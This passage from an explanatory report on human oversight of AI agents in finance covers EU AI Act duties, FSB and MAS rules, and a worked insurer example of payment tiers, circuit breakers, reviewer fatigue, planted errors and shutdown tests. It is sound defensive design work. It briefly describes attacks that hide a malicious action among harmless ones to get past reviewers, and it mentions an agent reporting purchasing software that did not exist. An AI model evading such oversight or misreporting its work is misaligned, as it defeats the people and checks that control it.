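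The duty to make people aware of automation bias seems the weakest of the five. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment with banking and human resources professionals, a warning did not stop a biased model from affecting their choices.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell the provider if it finds a serious problem. Deployers generally have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Banks can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties through procedures that financial law already requires.

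A bank that uses a general-purpose agent to assess loan applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the design and documentation duties of that role, even if it did not train the model. Banks that expect their technology supplier to deal with Article 14 could easily overlook this.

Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. A bank could let the system grant and refuse loans by itself, as long as competent people can monitor, override and stop it. The Act does require two people to verify results in one situation, when a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, with some exceptions.

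### Which financial uses the Act covers

The Act lists two high-risk uses that are specific to finance. One is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except where the AI is used to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Entries that apply to every employer, such as the one on recruitment, may also cover banks and insurers.

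The list does not include trading, paying suppliers, valuing houses or preparing accounts. A system that scores applicants for a €500 credit card would be high-risk under the Act, but an agent that sends a company's entire cash balance to the wrong account would not be high-risk for that reason alone. The list reflects the Act's purpose, which is to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights rather than to prevent firms from losing money. Articles 14 and 26 would not have applied to the automated systems at Knight Capital or Zillow, even if European firms had run them.

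The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, including credit and insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that forms part of regulated products, such as machinery.

Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. That gives a bank a reason to install a lending system early and then avoid changing it significantly. It is also unclear whether a supplier's update counts as a significant design change, since a new model release can change decisions without changing the system's stated purpose.

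Loan applicants have some protection in the meantime. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by a machine. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the customer can then usually ask for a person to intervene and can contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee relay the score.

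### What triggers a person's involvement

The three sets of rules differ most in what brings a person into the decision.

| | Financial Stability Board | MAS proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers human involvement | Triggers that the firm sets according to risk | The firm's assessment of impact, complexity and reliance | The system's purpose, if it is on the high-risk list |
| Whom the firm must identify | Staff responsible for oversight at each stage, in the June draft | Senior managers, through separate accountability guidelines | Competent people with authority to oversee the system |
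| What happens if the firm ignores it | No penalty from the Board, though national supervisors may object | No fine for the breach itself, but it can affect how MAS assesses the firm | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

An approval trigger based on an amount would miss many of the decisions the AI Act covers, such as refusing a €3,000 loan, which is trivial to a bank but may matter a great deal to the applicant. The Act would not require anyone to review a €3 million payment to a supplier. A bank that operates in the EU therefore needs both kinds of rule, because its register of high-risk systems under the Act may not include every agent that could cause a large loss.

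None of the three sets of rules requires a single executive to answer for everything an agent does. The person a bank assigns under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act might be a loan officer with the authority to override a refusal but no say over the budget, the supplier or the number of staff. If she had 300 cases to review in a day, she couldn't give herself more time. The bank would still have to decide which executive is responsible for her workload, with little help from the Act.

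For most firms, the EU's maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could face up to €300 million. National authorities will decide actual fines case by case. The bank, as deployer, would pay the fine for breaching Article 26, not the loan officer. MAS has milder measures, but a bank that needs its regulator's goodwill every year may take a poor assessment almost as seriously as a fine.

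### Prescriptive examples and untested claims

Financial firms broadly supported the Financial Stability Board's approach. JPMorganChase, the largest American bank, told the Board it was "strongly aligned" with the approach. Firms mainly worried that supervisors would start treating voluntary examples as requirements. GFMA (2026), a letter from the Global Financial Markets Association, welcomed the Board's leadership but argued that neither the practices nor the case studies should become prescriptive.

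The worry is reasonable. Suppose a case study describes a global bank where two people approve every payment above $10,000 that an agent makes. An examiner might then ask why a small broker does not do the same. The broker, with three people in its finance team, may protect itself better by letting its agent pay only twelve suppliers whose accounts somebody has confirmed. If the examiner insists on two approvers, the broker will probably add a second signature from someone who knows nothing about the payment.

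But firms also benefit from vague guidance, because it is hard to show that they have failed to follow it. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, by contrast, raised concerns about a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI sells independent assessments of AI, so it gains if regulators ask for more of them. Still, Knight Capital's certificate and the Andon Labs agent's imaginary purchasing software both showed that the gap exists.

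Stephen T, who responded to the consultation as an individual, wanted the Board to turn aspirations into controls that an examiner can test. He proposed that firms set a time limit for completely shutting down a high-risk agent, measured from the decision to shut it down, and test whether they can meet it. Firms would have to cancel the agent's permissions in every system, not only the one where somebody noticed the problem.

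The time limit matters because an agent can do a lot while staff are disconnecting it. If it makes 20 payments a minute averaging £8,000, the amount that leaves during a fifteen-minute shutdown is:

20 × 15 × £8,000 = £2.4 million

A one-minute shutdown would reduce this to £160,000. A firm can truthfully say it has a kill switch without ever having tested it, but it would not know which figure is more accurate.

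This proposal also addresses much of the industry's objection, because it requires a result and lets each firm choose the method. The global bank might cancel an agent's access through a central identity system, while the small broker might phone its bank and have the account frozen. An examiner can ask either firm to demonstrate its method on a test agent, and can test approvals by submitting a false payment to see whether anyone stops it. These tests take staff time and can't cover every failure, but passing them is better evidence that a firm's controls work than a signed policy is.

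## Setting approvals, limits and circuit breakers by risk: a worked example

The Financial Stability Board and Singapore's regulator leave firms to decide which payments need a person's approval, so each firm has to work out its own amounts.

A hypothetical American insurer uses an AI agent to pay 2,000 supplier invoices a day. The agent sends four payments a minute for just over eight hours, and the payments it makes without approval average about $1,000. All numbers for this insurer, including those in the tables, are illustrative, and a real firm would use its own records.

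### Sorting payments into four tiers

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends three tiers for an agent's actions. The agent takes some actions alone, notifies a person when it takes others, and waits for approval before taking the rest. An action's tier depends on its impact and whether it can be reversed. Microsoft also considers how quickly a change takes effect. The insurer adds a fourth tier for actions the agent may never take.

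| Tier | Which payments (illustrative) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Up to $2,000, to an account that a person has confirmed, with a matching invoice, order and delivery note | The agent pays |
| Reported afterwards | $2,000 to $10,000, on the same conditions | The agent pays, and a clerk checks an hourly list |
| Needs approval | Over $10,000, to an unconfirmed account, or with documents that don't match | The agent prepares the payment and waits |
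| Forbidden | Over $500,000, in cryptocurrency, or to an account under investigation for fraud; also any edit to bank details or limits | Separate software blocks it |

The riskiest feature of a payment should decide its tier. If the insurer added up points for each feature instead, a low amount could outweigh a new bank account, and a fraudster could collect $300 at a time without anyone reviewing the payments.

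The insurer's chance of recovering an overpayment depends largely on who received it. It can deduct an overpayment to a regular supplier from the next invoice, but a stranger may disappear. A supplier who receives too little will complain, while one who receives too much may say nothing until the insurer compares its records with the supplier's statement at the end of the month. The hourly list should therefore show how much each supplier has received that month, next to its usual monthly total.

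### The most the agent can lose before it stops

The insurer can calculate the largest possible loss from payments the agent makes without approval:

maximum loss = payments per minute × cap per payment × minutes to detect and stop

4 × $10,000 × 30 = $1.2 million

This assumes that every payment is wrong, reaches the $10,000 cap and is never recovered. A real loss would usually be much smaller, but the insurer needs to know whether it could bear the worst one.

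A cumulative cap limits the total. Suppose software adds up the agent's unapproved payments over the last 30 minutes, and pauses the agent before any payment that would take the total above $200,000. The maximum loss is then the smaller of the two amounts:

the smaller of $1.2 million and $200,000 = $200,000

At four payments of $10,000 a minute, the agent would reach the cap in five minutes. In a normal half-hour it pays about $120,000, so the cap leaves room for ordinary business. The agent must stay paused until a person restarts it. If it resumed by itself as old payments dropped out of the 30-minute total, it could lose another $200,000 every half-hour.

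The insurer also has to enforce the rate of four payments a minute as a limit. If four is only the usual rate, a faulty agent might send 100 a minute, and without the cumulative cap the exposure would be $30 million. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends limiting how many sub-agents (agents started by another agent) can run at once and how often they can call other software. The insurer should apply its rate limit and cumulative cap to all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate limits could lose ten times as much.

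The insurer should base the 30-minute figure on measurements. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's draft, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggested measuring how long firms take to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile wrong actions. For the first part of the formula, the insurer needs only the time between sending the first wrong payment and sending the last.

Delaying payments can help as much as detecting faults sooner. If the insurer holds each payment for an hour before releasing it to the bank, a fault that staff find and stop within 30 minutes costs nothing. Suppliers often allow several weeks for payment, so the delay does little harm. The calculations here assume no hold, because some payments will be urgent.

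### Why a limit on single payments is not enough

Suppose a fault makes the agent lose track of which invoices it has paid. In the afternoon it pays 1,000 of the morning's invoices again, at an average of $1,000 each. The insurer loses $1 million, at least until suppliers return the money, even though few of the payments come close to $10,000.

Lowering the cap on single payments to $5,000 would halve the maximum loss in the formula, but it would stop few of these duplicates. The cumulative cap would not stop them either, because the agent is still sending four payments a minute of the usual size and the half-hourly total stays at about $120,000.

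A hard limit of one payment per invoice number would block the duplicates. But a fraudster who has taken over a supplier's email could send 25 new invoices for $1,900 each, a total of $47,500. If the forged documents match, every payment falls into the lowest tier, so the insurer also needs a weekly cap on payments to each supplier, such as 150% of its usual total, with approval required for anything above that.

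### How many payments people can review

If 3% of the payments need approval and each takes six minutes to review, the workload is:

2,000 × 0.03 × 6 minutes = 360 minutes, or six hours a day

One person could do this, though splitting the work between two would be better. At month-end the number might double to 120 payments, or twelve hours of work.

Suppose a cautious manager lowers the approval threshold from $10,000 to $5,000, which raises the share of payments that needs approval to 8%. The reviewers then have 160 payments a day, or sixteen hours of work. If they still have only six hours, they can spend just over two minutes on each payment.

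| | Threshold of $10,000 | Threshold of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to review each day | 60 | 160 |
| Wrong payments among them | 6 | 8 |
| Share of wrong payments that reviewers catch | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong payments caught | 4.8 | 4 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

With the lower threshold, the reviewers check two more wrong payments but catch fewer in total. They also miss more of the largest ones, which they were already checking. To catch as many as before, they would have to spot at least 60% of the wrong payments.

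The size of the fall from 80% to 50% is invented, but there is evidence that attention falls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who reviewed a coding agent's actions. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers caught 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The insurer's reviewers together handle more than 50 requests every day. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic sells that check. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. An invoice is easier to check than a computer command, because the reviewer can compare it with an order.

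Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners whose software reminded them about recommended care. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per appointment. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Ignoring a reminder can be the right decision, so these results don't measure mistakes. But they suggest the insurer should avoid asking the same question repeatedly. For example, once a clerk has confirmed a new supplier's account, later payments to it shouldn't need approval just because the supplier is new.

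A lower threshold also makes errors rarer among the payments under review, from one in ten to one in twenty in this example. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when researchers reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%.

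*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a certain number of reviews and then gets worse. The safest policy sent 64% to 72% of the actions to the reviewer, and sending all of them let more dangerous actions through. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and most of the study's 125 coding actions were deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't apply to invoices. In the simulation, an attacker also hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. A fraudster could similarly send the insurer dozens of odd but genuine-looking invoices before a forged one.

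The insurer therefore needs to limit its reviewers' workload as well as the agent's payments. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. If the load is too high, the firm should slow the agent, pause less important work or add reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into the software around agents, suggests narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing is better for the insurer because a second approver would double the work when reviewers already have too much.

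Once requests reach 80 in a day, the insurer's software could stop the agent from taking invoices from new suppliers until the next morning. Clerks would handle any invoices due before then. This would also keep the clerks in practice.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

The insurer can measure what share of wrong payments its reviewers catch by planting some in the queue, a test that Reid and colleagues recommend. Planting two on each of 20 working days gives 40 tests a month. If reviewers catch 32, the estimated catch rate is 80%. Separate software must block every planted payment, even if a reviewer approves it.

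Planted errors may not make people more careful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also caused more false alarms. Reading an invoice is a different task from visual search, but the insurer should still use planted errors mainly to decide how much it can rely on its reviewers. If reviewers catch fewer of them as the afternoon goes on, the insurer can rotate reviewers between tasks, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends.

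### Sampling the payments nobody approved

Reviewers see only 60 of the 2,000 payments before they leave, so somebody also has to check a random sample of the rest. If 1% of payments are wrong, the chance that a sample of n payments contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a 95% chance, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The insurer has to check 299 payments. If it finds no errors, it has reasonable evidence that fewer than 1% are wrong. If it finds one, it would need a larger sample to estimate the true rate.

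The calculation assumes that every payment is equally likely to be in the sample. If the tester took all 299 from Monday, she would miss a fault that began on Wednesday. It also assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. For a single batch of 2,000 with 20 wrong payments, 277 would be enough.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tester recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 60% of them, she will find errors in only 0.6% of payments, so she needs to check 498. She should also check some of the largest payments separately.

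Checking 299 payments at six minutes each would take almost 30 hours. The insurer can spread this over a working week by checking 60 a day, which adds six hours of work daily. That may be too expensive to continue forever, but it is sensible for the first few months and after a new model release.

### Choosing when the breaker trips

A low threshold stops a fault early but also stops ordinary business more often. The insurer can estimate the number of false stops by running last year's payments through the breaker at several thresholds. It then compares the yearly costs:

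expected cost = false stops × cost of each + serious faults × loss from each

In the table, a false stop costs $1,000 in staff time and late fees. A serious fault happens once every two years and loses the full amount the threshold allows.

| Threshold for any 30 minutes | False stops a year | Cost of false stops | Expected loss from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 40 | $40,000 | $75,000 | $115,000 |
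| $200,000 | 4 | $4,000 | $100,000 | $104,000 |
| $300,000 | 0 | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The $200,000 threshold is cheapest, but not by much. If a false stop cost only $500, the totals for the first two rows would be $95,000 and $102,000, and the lower threshold would be better. The frequency of serious faults is mostly a guess for a new agent, so the insurer should try several values. It should also reject any threshold that allows a loss it couldn't bear, even if that threshold has the lowest expected cost.

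If false stops are frequent, staff may also get used to restarting the agent without investigating. If the insurer raises the threshold for a busy month-end, the change should expire automatically, unlike the change that Citigroup's London desk left in place for two years.

A second breaker can count blocked actions instead of dollars. Anthropic's coding agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, if it can't make progress. The insurer could pause its agent after three blocked payments in a row. A properly working agent should rarely attempt forbidden payments, so this might catch a fault before much money moves.

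### Stopping, restarting and testing

When a breaker trips, the software should stop sending payments at once, including any that a reviewer has approved but the bank hasn't received. The agent can keep preparing invoices, but its proposals stay in a queue. Staff ask the bank to recall suspicious payments that have already left. Two clerks handle urgent invoices by hand, following the maker-checker rule. They mark each one as paid in the record that the agent's software checks, so the agent doesn't pay it again.

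The head of payments and a tester from the risk department must both agree to a restart. The designer can explain and repair the fault but can't restart the agent, because designers may be too confident in their own repairs. If the repair changes the model, prompts or tools, the new version needs the same review as any other change.

The insurer should restart the agent gradually. Having a person approve every payment in the first hour would take 24 hours of review, so the insurer could review only the first 20, then let the agent make payments of up to $2,000 each for an hour before restoring its full limits. A two-hour stop leaves a backlog of 480 invoices, and paying them all at once would send about $480,000 and trip the breaker again. The insurer should pay them at the usual rate, starting with the most urgent.

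The insurer tests the breaker every month on a copy of the system that can't move money. The tester sends payments until the total passes $200,000 and checks that the breaker blocks the next one. She repeats the test with the payment records unavailable, because a breaker that can't calculate the total should stop the agent. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults such as missing or delayed data to see whether the whole system contains them. They also recommend that stopping a main agent should stop its sub-agents, so the tester looks for any still running.

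Every quarter, the head of payments orders an unannounced stop of the live system, the kind of shutdown test that Stephen T proposed. Suppose the 30 minutes in the loss formula allows 20 to detect a fault and 10 to stop the agent. If the stop takes 25 minutes in the test, the total rises to 45 minutes, and the exposure without the cumulative cap rises from $1.2 million to $1.8 million. The insurer must then speed up the stop or lower the payment cap.

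### Who may approve, stop and restart

Anyone in the table below may order a stop without asking permission. Reid and colleagues argue that reviewers need this authority because without it they can approve payments but can't intervene when something goes wrong. Restarting always requires two people.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve, so their bonuses shouldn't depend on how quickly the insurer pays its invoices. For each decision, the software records the reviewer's name, the reason and the time, as AWS recommends. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that such records can be used to trace careless approvals to a person, though they can't ensure that the person reviewed the payment properly.

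A deputy has the same restrictions as the person they replace, except that the chief financial officer's deputy can lower a limit but not raise one. This prevents anyone from loosening the controls while the accountable individual is away. The insurer would add everyone's name and phone number to the table.

| Role | Authority | What they may not do | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief financial officer, the accountable individual | Sets the tiers and limits, and answers to the board for losses | Restart the agent alone | Financial controller |
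| Head of payments | Runs the workflow, lowers limits and agrees to restarts | Raise limits | Deputy head of payments |
| Payment reviewers | Approve or refuse payments in the third tier | Approve a payment they entered | Trained clerks from another team |
| Risk tester | Draws the samples, plants errors, tests the stop and agrees to restarts | Build or repair the agent | Another tester in the risk department |
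| Designer | Builds and repairs the agent | Approve payments, change live limits or restart | Second designer |
| Duty engineer | Cuts the agent's access to the bank as soon as anyone here orders a stop | Restore access without both approvals | Engineer on call |
| Head of internal audit | Checks the records and reports to the board | Run any of the controls | Senior auditor |
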